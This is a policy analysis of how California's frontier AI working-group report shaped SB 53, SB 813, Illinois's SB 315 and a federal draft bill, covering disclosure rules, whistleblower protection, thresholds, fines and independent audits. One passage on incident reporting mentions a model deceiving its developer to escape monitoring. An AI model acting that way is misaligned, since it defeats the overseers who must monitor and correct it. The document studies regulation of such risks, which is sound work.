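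The final chapter on whistleblowers contains none of these. Its example of conduct that is dangerous but legal is still a company that breaches its own safety policy, although the authors suggest that legislators consider broader protection for people who report risks in good faith. The missing reference is the more serious omission. The authors discuss federal and European whistleblower law, but a Californian legislator first needs to know what Californian law already covers, because a new bill could otherwise repeat it.

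Bommasani and colleagues list protection for people who are not employees among their additions, but this overstates the passage, in which they take no position on whether the law should cover contractors. They call that a central question and observe that covering contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, which responds to the final version, criticises this caution. European Union law already protects suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and others who deal with a company professionally, and it requires companies with more than 50 employees to maintain internal reporting channels. The campaigners say that most of the AI companies already comply in Europe, so extending the same channels to California should cost little. They give no cost figures, but their argument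 puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the cost would be high.

They also complain that Bommasani and colleagues did not call for tougher penalties, although California caps fines at $10,000 per employee for each violation and staff at these companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year. The authors explain in a footnote that they chose not to explore enforcement, though they acknowledge that it is essential to the design of such a law.

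Industry bodies did not get everything they wanted either. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, told the group that its emphasis on disclosing training data "may be excessive" and that testing a model in its intended setting would be more informative. The group kept the emphasis, noting that large developers scored an average of only 32% for transparency about their data sources and that openness about data matters for competition, safety, security and copyright. The association may also have weakened its case by reusing old material. Its letter refers to "medical product sponsors" and addresses the scholars as "the agency".

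AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the authors to explain why California needed new rules when existing laws might be enough. Yet Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another industry body, had told CalMatters that the draft reviewed existing law with great care. Bommasani and colleagues partly addressed the industry's concern by adding references to harmonising rules between jurisdictions, so that companies would not have to report the same thing several times.

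### Evidence that arrived after the comments

Bommasani and colleagues also added several paragraphs on new evidence of risk. Commenters had pressed them to update their account of AI, but some of the new material is too recent to have come from the comment round, which closed on 8 April. For example, they cite the extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in late May. They could include this only because final publication came ten weeks after the comment deadline. When a subject changes this fast, time for revision can be as useful as the comments.

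### Calls for more detail

The most common complaint in the published reactions is that the draft was too general. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see, and he asked for recommendations that legislators could act on. CDT was much more favourable but also wanted detail. It explained that a company can satisfy a vague disclosure rule by reporting a model's risk as "low" or "medium", which outsiders cannot check. CDT wanted developers to disclose enough about their methods for independent experts to repeat the tests, and to update the information regularly because small changes to a model add up.

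CDT also asked for ways to give qualified outsiders access to models before release. Bommasani and colleagues call for companies to disclose how much time and access such testers had and who paid them, but their section on third-party assessment focuses on protecting researchers who test publicly available models.

Several respondents pointed out that the draft never precisely defined an adverse event. In their list of changes, the authors say they put more emphasis on starting adverse event reporting with a narrow definition, so that large numbers of minor reports do not hide the important ones. This advice is useful, but someone else still has to write the definition.

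The authors stayed general because detailed rules would have been hard to reconcile with their promise not to argue for or against any bill. They accepted that disclosure is most valuable when it has a clear purpose and leads to action, but they left legislators to decide what companies must disclose, how often and to whom.

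## From the California report to SB 53

Bommasani and colleagues left open which companies must disclose what, and to whom, so State Senator Scott Wiener had to decide this in SB 53. His bill came closest to their advice in mid-July 2025, a month after they published the report, when it also required outside audits. The final version, which Newsom signed in September, still repeated much of the report's language but had lost most of the provisions for checking what companies say.

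### Nine months of amendments

AGORA dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report, so Wiener started without the group's findings. Before he rewrote it, the bill covered the two subjects in the title it still had in July, "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, who cannot afford the machines that large developers use. The whistleblower provisions were meant to protect people who warned of dangers at AI companies. Wiener had included both ideas in SB 1047, so neither came from the report. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before the bill contained any duty to publish safety plans.

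Wiener rewrote the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The new version covered any developer that had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The developer would have to publish a "safety and security protocol" explaining how it tested for and reduced catastrophic risks. It would also have to publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state's Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days. The Attorney General could change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The bill provided for fines but left the amounts blank.

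At its hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments, and Wiener agreed to them. From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether each developer had followed its own protocol. Developers would have to publish the capability levels at which they would treat a model as dangerous, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of any incident that put lives at immediate risk. The amendments also exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less, set fines of up to $10 million, and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

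The committee argued strongly for the audits, quoting the report at length on the limits of what developers can learn about their own products and comparing a company that assesses itself to a student who grades her own exam. It noted that New York's legislature had just passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, that required audits. Commenters on the draft report had warned that there were few qualified auditors, and the committee chose a 2030 start date to give the auditing industry time to grow.

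Wiener took the audits out again on 5 September. He also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee reviewed the new text six days later and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### The principles and the findings

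SB 53 opens with findings, the statements in which an American legislature gives its reasons for acting. The drafters borrowed most openly from the report in these findings, which impose no duties. In finding (c), the legislature credits the working group with "sound principles", and five of the report's eight principles reappear in later findings, some almost word for word.

| Principle in the report | Finding in the July text | Finding in the final law |
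|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance AI's benefits against its material risks | Kept, without the opening words about evidence | "Material risks" becomes "the potential for material risks" |
| 2. Use a broad range of evidence | None | None |
| 3. Make good design choices early | None | None |
| 4. Align incentives to protect consumers and reward good safety practice | Word for word | Word for word |
| 5. Use transparency to advance accountability, competition and trust | Kept, without "as part of a trust-but-verify approach" | "Given current information deficits" also gone |
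| 6. Use whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information | Kept, without "third-party evaluations" | Same as July |
| 7. Monitor AI's effects through adverse event reporting | Kept, without the part about modernising regulators' powers | "Adverse event" becomes "incident" |
| 8. Design thresholds to fit their purpose | No equivalent, but a separate finding defends the figure of 10^26 | None |

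The most important omission is from principle 6, where Bommasani and colleagues named third-party evaluations as one of three "key instruments to increase transparency". Finding (h) keeps the rest of their sentence but leaves out "third-party evaluations".

Those words were not deleted with the audit requirement in September, because they were already missing on 8 July. When the committee added the audit requirement eight days later, it did not change the finding. For about seven weeks, the bill would have required outside audits while its list of key instruments omitted outside evaluation. The most likely explanation is that the drafters trimmed the principle to match the 8 July version, which did not require any company to use an outside evaluator. They may also have wanted to avoid a fight over audits, which SB 1047 had required, but the committee's analysis doesn't explain the omission.

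Other findings became weaker between July and September. The July version of the bill said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. Bommasani and colleagues had called the evidence "unclear but growing", so the drafters had kept only the half that favoured their bill. The final version says only that "there is concern", a claim that is easier to defend but can be established without a research review.

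The July text also included a warning that companies' internal research can create a "significant information asymmetry" between them and the public. The final law replaces this with a milder finding that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do. The drafters still made a case for compulsory disclosure by adding a finding that some developers' voluntary reports are inconsistent and insufficient. They also added finding (o), in which the legislature cites the report and its own hearings as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk.

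### From recommendations to duties

Copying a sentence into the findings places no obligation on anyone. The table therefore compares the report's main recommendations with the requirements in the bill after the July hearing and in the current law.

| Recommendation | Bill after the July hearing | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices and how they justify them | Protocol "in specific detail", including danger thresholds | Framework describing the company's approach, which it must follow |
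| Companies disclose safety tests before release, and how independent the outside testers were | Results and reasoning, with testers' access, independence and constraints | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside involvement |
| Developers must report incidents and users may, under a narrow definition at first | Reports to the Attorney General; theft of a model counts even if nobody is hurt | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services; theft counts only if it causes death or injury |
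| Whistleblowers have protection, perhaps for dangers that break no law; no position on contractors | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside researchers have a safe harbour | None | None |
| Third parties assess risks | Yearly audits of compliance from 2030 | No requirement |
| Thresholds do not rest on compute alone or on generic company size | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | 10^26 operations for basic duties, plus $500 million in revenue for full duties |

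The July bill would have required a company to describe its tests and safeguards in specific detail. The final law requires a company's safety framework to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity, danger thresholds and the use of outside assessors. A company could satisfy much of this with general language. But the final law explicitly requires a company to comply with its framework, and it can be fined if it does not, which makes its voluntary promises binding. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Bullock and Arnold had warned the working group about the same incentive in whistleblower rules that depend on a company's own policy.

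The July bill would have required developers' transparency reports to include most of the details that Bommasani and colleagues wanted disclosed about outside testers, including their access, their independence and any limits on what they could publish. Developers would also have had to explain why they decided to release a model. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, traced that provision to a sentence in the California report about justifying safety decisions. The final law dropped both requirements, so a company need only summarise its risk assessments, their results, the steps it took under its framework and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company might comply by saying that it hired a testing firm, without disclosing that the firm had only two days and a strict confidentiality agreement.

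Companies can use a powerful model internally for months before they release it. The July bill would have required them to publish any assessment of the catastrophic risks of doing so. Instead, they now send a confidential summary of any such assessment to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Three industry bodies, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected even to this and told legislators that the report "warns against this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted does not support them, because it advises care in publishing details of specific vulnerabilities, whereas the bill required a summary that the public would never see. The report's next paragraph says that companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government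 keeps it secure. The confidential route is therefore within the report's advice, although Bommasani and colleagues generally preferred public disclosure because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm.

The law's incident reporting rules match the basic design in the report. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Anyone else may report one, and the Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports.

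The final law defines an incident more narrowly than the July bill did. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the July bill would have given the developer 15 days to report the theft. Under the final law, the developer does not have to report it until it leads to death or bodily injury. Property damage caused by a model that escapes its developer's control also no longer counts as an incident, unless the damage is large enough to qualify as a catastrophe.

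Wiener could defend this by pointing to the report's advice to start with a narrow definition. But Bommasani and colleagues also describe how reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, and a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is a near miss. The final law covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report also suggests that the responsible agency might have the power to widen the definition as it learns more, but the law's incident provisions do not give the Office of Emergency Services that power.

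One September change did bring the bill closer to the report's advice against making companies report the same thing to several governments. The Office of Emergency Services may now accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of California's.

The July bill's whistleblower protections defined an employee broadly enough to include freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. The September version protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would not be covered. She could probably still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code if she reported a breach of the law, but not if she reported a danger that broke no law.

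The report took no position on contractors, so the final law does not contradict it on that point. The law improves on the report in another respect. The report's example of dangerous but legal conduct was a company violating its own safety policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its published framework also breaks the law, so a covered employee who reports the violation is protected. A covered employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

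### Researchers and auditors

The report recommends two ways for outsiders to check a company's claims. One is a formal risk assessment, which the July audits would have partly provided. The auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. They would not have tested the model themselves, so even a perfect audit could have certified that a company had followed a poor protocol.

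Neither the July bill nor the final law provides a safe harbour for independent researchers who test a model in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid such work, and Bommasani and colleagues mention a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this protection.

The missing safe harbour is harder to explain than the missing audits. Audits cost companies money and depend on a profession that barely existed in 2025, which are reasonable grounds for delay, but neither applies to a safe harbour. The legislature would have had to define a good-faith researcher, since a criminal could also claim to be testing a model, but the drafters could have adapted similar protections from computer security. In July the committee quoted the report's argument for third-party assessment at length, yet it proposed only audits and did not mention the safe harbour.

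Removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions widens this gap. Companies often pay outside specialists, known as red-teamers, to attack a model and find its weaknesses. The July bill barred developers from using contracts to stop these specialists from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. The committee acknowledged in September that the whistleblower provisions no longer protect red-teamers or auditors. These outsiders are the people best placed to notice that a company has misdescribed its tests, but they have less protection than the company's own safety staff. Other states have since returned to outside assessment.

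### Company size and computing power

The thresholds determine who must meet these requirements. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to use training compute, if at all, only as a first filter, and to keep the ability to change both the measure and the cutoff. They also warned against "generic developer-level thresholds", meaning ordinary measures of company size such as revenue.

The final law has two tiers. Let $C$ be the computing operations used for a model, including later fine-tuning, and let $R$ be the developer's revenue in the previous calendar year in millions of dollars, including that of its affiliates. A developer has the basic duties if

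$$C > 10^{26}$$

and the full duties if

$$C > 10^{26} \quad \text{and} \quad R > 500$$

The basic duties are to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short transparency report. That report gives the company's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Readers cannot judge from these details whether the model is dangerous. Only a company with the full duties has to publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments.

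Four invented developers show how the amendments moved the line.

| Developer | Largest model (operations) | Annual revenue | 8 July | 16 July | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Full duties | None | Basic duties |
| Growing AI company | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Technology giant | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
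| Large company with a smaller model | 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | None | None | None |

The September amendments therefore relaxed the rules for the growing company but tightened them for the start-up, which had been fully exempt as of the July hearing. They also limited the final law to models above the compute threshold. The July bill had required a covered developer to explain why it left any of its smaller foundation models out of its safety protocol.

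SB 53's thresholds can reasonably be seen as following the report. Compute is no longer the only test. It serves as a first filter, and revenue then determines which companies have the heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues also write that good regulation is proportionate and should leave organisations with the resources to comply, which is a reason to ask less of small companies. They objected to company-size tests partly because these might catch huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this problem because a supermarket chain, for example, has duties under it only if it trains a frontier model, and in that case the duties are probably justified.

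The law also adopts the report's criteria for choosing a threshold. The report compares thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. California's Department of Technology must consider these three points, in nearly the same terms, when it makes its yearly recommendations on the definitions. This borrowing is at least as close as any in the findings, and it has legal effect.

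The case against the revenue test starts with the report's other objection to company-size tests, that small companies can build influential and risky models. The report's example was the Chinese company DeepSeek. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has much revenue, and the revenue test would exempt it from SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework.

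Adding revenue also does little to fix the weakness of compute as a measure of risk, since compute mainly tracks how much a developer spent and revenue mainly tracks how much it could afford to spend. Neither measures what a model can do or how many people use it, both of which Bommasani and colleagues discuss as measures. They wanted a first filter followed by closer scrutiny, but SB 53's revenue test exempts companies from the full duties without any scrutiny of their models. The law's definition counts later fine-tuning but does not mention distillation.

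The reasoning behind the revenue test was weak from the start. In July the committee quoted the report's criticism of compute thresholds and presented a $100 million revenue test as the response. It took the figure from a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published the week before, and it did not mention that the report advised against tests of this kind. The committee also argued that small start-ups should not carry heavy burdens, which is a legitimate aim, and it could have defended the test on that ground alone.

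On balance, the law departs from the report's advice on thresholds, but less than the revenue test suggests, because the basic tier still requires small frontier developers to report serious incidents. The departure matters most for the safety framework, the law's central requirement. Legislators could have protected small companies and also followed the report by reserving the full duties for developers whose models met some test of dangerous capability, whatever their revenue. But such tests were immature in 2025, as the report acknowledged, and a company would not have known in advance whether the law covered it, whereas revenue is easy to check.

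The law is also less adaptable than the July version, which let the Attorney General redefine a covered developer. Wiener had added that power in response to the report's advice about replacing the measure, and his statement for the July hearing credited the report with the idea. Under the law, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the definition, which the legislature must then pass.

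### Who asked for the cuts

The committee says that the September amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an association of technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Their letter for the July hearing contains many of the changes he later made.

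They wanted the bill to require less detail about safety protocols, and the final law requires companies to describe only their approach. They asked that existing documents such as model cards satisfy the transparency requirement, with a high-level summary of evaluations and any outside involvement, and the final law allows something close to this. They found the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" contradictory, and only "single incident" remained. They wanted exclusions for publicly available information and for cases where a model did not materially contribute to the harm, and Wiener added both. They also objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered.

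Wiener gave the coalition more than it had asked for on contractors. The coalition's July letter objected to calling contractors "employees" because this might cause legal confusion elsewhere. It proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The final law uses "covered employee" and leaves contractors out.

The letters do not show who asked for the audits to be removed. The coalition was responding to the 8 July version of the bill, which did not include audits, and by September they were gone. The letters also do not show who asked for the removal of the $10 million fine, which the committee proposed only at the July hearing.

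The coalition did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, but Wiener had instead raised the revenue threshold fivefold. In September the coalition quoted the report's warning about company-size tests to support its position, and it read the report correctly on this point. It may have had commercial reasons for citing the report, since large companies benefit if their smaller rivals have the same duties, but that does not make the argument wrong.

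The bill also kept a broad group of supporters, including AI safety organisations, the state's federation of labour unions and the University of California. Anthropic, which trains frontier models, also supported it. The company wrote to legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and several competitors already followed, and that without a law companies might be pressured to cut back their safety programmes. A company that already follows such practices has little to lose from the requirements and benefits if everyone else has to meet them.

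### The lower fine

The cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million sounds like a tenfold reduction, but it applied only to the worst repeat offenders. The July hearing had produced a scale:

| Violation | Maximum fine, July | Maximum fine, final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million, depending on severity |
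| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million, depending on severity |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty for lesser violations rose, so the industry coalition complained in September that a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and again asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A court is unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a late document, since the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

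The weakness is at the top of the scale, where a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company with the full duties. A company that expects a 50% chance that the state will discover a violation, and cares only about the fine, gains by breaking the law whenever this saves it more than $500,000. Under the July scale, that threshold would have been $5 million for a repeated and dangerous violation. Bad publicity may deter a company more than either amount, but only if someone outside the company learns of the violation, and the final law has fewer provisions to ensure this.

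### "Seeks to implement"

The committee wrote in the opening summary of its September analysis that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", almost the same words it had used in July. Further into the July analysis, it wrote that the bill "incorporates major provisions and recommendations" of the working group, but the corresponding description in September was that the bill incorporates "some" of them. Wiener's statement for the July hearing cited the report repeatedly, while his September statement did not mention it.

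On the first page of its analysis, the committee says that the bill put the report into practice and lists the removal of audits separately, among the changes. It does not explain until page 23 that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so a legislator who read only the first page would have missed the connection. The California report also asks readers to treat its eight principles as a package, which makes it harder to say that a bill adopting only some of them implements the report. The Secure AI Project made a more exact claim in July, when it listed four recommendations that the bill carried out: published safety protocols, disclosure of tests before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. All four remain in the final law, though in weaker form.

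Anthropic's letter went further and argued that SB 53 implements the report's principle of "trust but verify" through its disclosure requirements. Disclosure mainly serves the "trust" part of that principle. The report treats verification as a separate step in which someone other than the developer can validate its claims, with help from whistleblowers and from legal protection for outside researchers. SB 53 protects some employees who act as whistleblowers, but it doesn't protect outside researchers. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General can therefore punish a company for lying, but she would first have to learn of the lie, most likely from one of the company's own safety staff.

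## Third-party assessment in later state laws

SB 53 left outside evaluation voluntary. Legislators in California and Illinois returned to the subject in 2026. Illinois's bill made outside audits compulsory, while California defined who is qualified to assess AI but did not require companies to use those assessors.

Bommasani and colleagues sort assessments by who does them. A developer can test its own model (first party), hire a contractor (second party), or let people with no commercial tie to it do the testing (third party). They want more third-party testing, partly because thousands of people are willing to do it, far more than any company employs. Outsiders also come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice harms that a developer's staff might miss, and they have less reason to soften their findings. A developer may also face less liability if outsiders have verified its safety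 practices.

That chapter identifies lack of permission as the main obstacle and does not list a shortage of evaluators. Anyone can already use most major models, but the terms of service often prohibit safety research. Evaluators also have no agreed rules on which models to test or how much notice to give a developer before publishing a flaw. They have no good way to warn everyone affected, and telling one developer isn't enough because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

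The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, quotes a different complaint from business groups. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade bodies called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different work. Probing a public chatbot for flaws requires skill and permission, while auditing a company requires access to its records and a professional standing that courts and regulators can rely on. California's two laws of September 2026 address the problem with company audits but not the one facing people who probe public chatbots.

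### How SB 813 changed

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official record, shows that he replaced its contents on 26 March with a plan for private regulators of AI. The Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except intentional misconduct.

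The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis that April severely criticized the bill. It described a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. Under the bill, if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The analysis also predicted that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. A coalition of consumer, children's and technology groups objected that the Attorney General seemed obliged to designate at least one certifier, even if no applicant was good enough. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the liability shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had met a certifier's standards.

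McNerney first reduced the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, which is close to how the Consumer Attorneys thought courts could already treat audits.

McNerney also gave up the bill's public regulator. The version heard in July 2026 would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, transport, cybersecurity and every other field using AI. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected the work to cost the state tens of millions of dollars. McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to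 6, and the Senate accepted the changes by 37 to 0. Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### Verifiers and registered auditors

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing how to assess them. An ordinary AI auditor checks whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. Anthropic, which supported the bill, explained that an IVO would also have the expertise to examine the model itself. This goes beyond the compliance-only audits that Wiener dropped from SB 53.

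By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and application requirements. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also decide how it will suspend or remove an IVO, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers ordinary auditors. Under an early version, described by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, auditors would enrol with the Government Operations Agency, which would keep a central list. Enrolled auditors could perform any audit required by law or regulation. According to CIO Dive, the signed version creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

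MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the lawmakers behind AB 1405 and SB 813 announced in June 2026 that they were amending the two bills to work together. AB 1405 would supply the auditors, and SB 813 would identify a more specialised group, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "effectively super-auditors". The July version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed, but the signed text has no such condition.

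As signed, SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, although the headline of Ramos's news report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise. An IVO has no legal right to see a company's models or records. It must report each year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on its findings. SB 813 therefore doesn't stop a developer from keeping an IVO's conclusions private if it dislikes them.

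The rules on money also changed late. The version of 24 August required an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Two days later McNerney removed "financial" and added that an IVO may accept payment at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state had offered no money for the assessments, so someone else had to pay for them. An evaluator paid this way can still hope that a favourable report will lead to another contract. Bommasani and colleagues would probably class an evaluator paid by the developer as a second-party contractor, since they value third parties for having no commercial ties. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent, but SB 813 provides neither.

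The strongest incentive to use an IVO may be the clause on lawsuits. The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent listed in the final Senate analysis, warned that it could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". This seems plausible, since a company could show a good audit to a court, and a rival without one might look careless. The alliance also pointed out that the clause covers audits under "identified" standards, which the bill does not define. Working groups of engineers and safety experts will help identify standards, but the law doesn't specify who will adopt them.

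### Whether SB 813 came from the California report

On the day of the signing, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office issued a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In it, the senator credited the report, claiming that the law "codifies one of the primary recommendations of the governor's blue-ribbon panel on AI".

The legislature's own documents offer little support for this. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), written for the January vote, does not mention the report, nor do the July committee analysis and the August floor analyses. The signed law has no findings in which the legislature could have cited it. The July analysis argues at length for auditing without using the report that the governor had commissioned on the subject. Its examples include the discovery in the 1980s that an American Airlines booking system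 always listed the airline's own flights first, and a 2016 investigation of racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. For frontier models, it relies mainly on Anthropic's policy proposals.

The timing also suggests a separate origin. McNerney added the plan for private regulators to his bill eight days after the working group published its draft, which is little time to design such a detailed scheme. The main benefit the plan offered developers was protection from lawsuits, whereas the report's safe harbour was for researchers. The more likely source is Fathom, which sponsored the bill and promoted its model of private verification.

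McNerney's claim fits the final law better than the original bill, because he removed the liability shield and added rules on independence. "Codifies" is still too strong, since the report recommended that outsiders test models, while SB 813 only helps companies find a qualified tester. The law has no safe harbour for researchers, no rules for disclosing flaws and no system for passing on warnings.

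### Compulsory audits in Illinois and New York

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The bill covers developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 53, it requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, but it adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor must report any material departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest.

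In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft takes up the Californian idea of an IVO but would require large frontier developers to retain one. A federal centre would license the IVOs.

| Measure | Who needs an assessment | What the assessor examines | Access | Who receives the results |
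|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Large developers, yearly from 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Materials reasonably necessary | Attorney General |
| SB 813, as signed | Nobody | Risks of a model or system | No right of access | No requirement to share them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, yearly | Compliance with the bill, and internal controls | Materials reasonably necessary | State officials; the public gets a summary |
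| Federal draft | Large developers, twice a year | Compliance, and whether the safety framework is adequate | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Federal centre; the public gets combined findings |

The Assembly committee describes SB 315 as largely mirroring SB 53. This is supported by the revenue threshold, which matches the figure Wiener adopted in September 2025. But SB 315's audit requirement cannot have come from the signed version of SB 53, which has none. It probably didn't originate in the California report either, since Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that policymakers in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits. The report may still have made such proposals more respectable.

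The committee that added audits to California's SB 53 in July 2025 cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent. New York's lawmakers later amended that act to resemble SB 53. Language from the California report could therefore have reached New York through SB 53, even if no one in Albany had read the report. This makes shared wording weak evidence that the report directly influenced New York's law. A citation in a sponsor's memo or a hearing would be much stronger. When the Assembly committee reviewed audit proposals in other states in July 2026, it described Illinois's at length and did not discuss New York's.

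### Arguments over auditors and mandates

The Assembly committee lists seven recent California bills that required independent audits in at least one version. None had become law with the requirement intact by July 2026. Earlier versions of SB 53, SB 503 (on health care) and SB 243 (on chatbots) included audits, but later versions dropped them. The committee thought the trade bodies' letter explained this record. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards they must use, and how to hold them accountable.

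That reading turned an objection to compulsory audits into an argument for SB 813. It also shows a circular problem, since legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors, and few firms will train auditors while nobody has to hire them. California started with the supply of auditors and Illinois with the demand for them. Illinois's approach could lead to poor audits at first, because auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the trade bodies say hardly any exist in this field. California could spend years writing criteria and then receive few applications. The dropped SB 53 provision was arguably better designed than either, since it would have guaranteed future demand while giving auditors until 2030 to prepare.

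The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also objected to separate state rules. TechNet cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers could face incompatible sets of "best practices". Both groups wanted California to rely on national and international standards bodies. McNerney partly accommodated them by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards, and to accept audits that a company has already commissioned for similar purposes, where practicable.

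Fathom argued that private verifiers could revise their methods faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the model "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". This is a good reason to keep technical tests out of statutes, but it doesn't address the Judiciary Committee's worry that verifiers would compete by being lenient. Fathom instead expects a "race to the top" in which companies seek verification to win customers. That depends on customers being able to tell a strict verifier from a lax one, and SB 813 lets them see the verifiers' methods but not their results.

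Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed the two bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). If Congress adopted the Obernolte and Trahan draft, large developers would need a federally licensed verifier, not just one designated by California.

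## The UK paper and British AI legislation

The British government published its papers on frontier AI 20 months before Newsom received his report, but by 1 December 2026 it had not introduced a bill on the subject. It acted on the call for research by founding an institute to test AI models and commissioning the international report that the Californian report later drew on. The lack of rules is harder to explain, because the next government promised them.

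### Four documents and four methods

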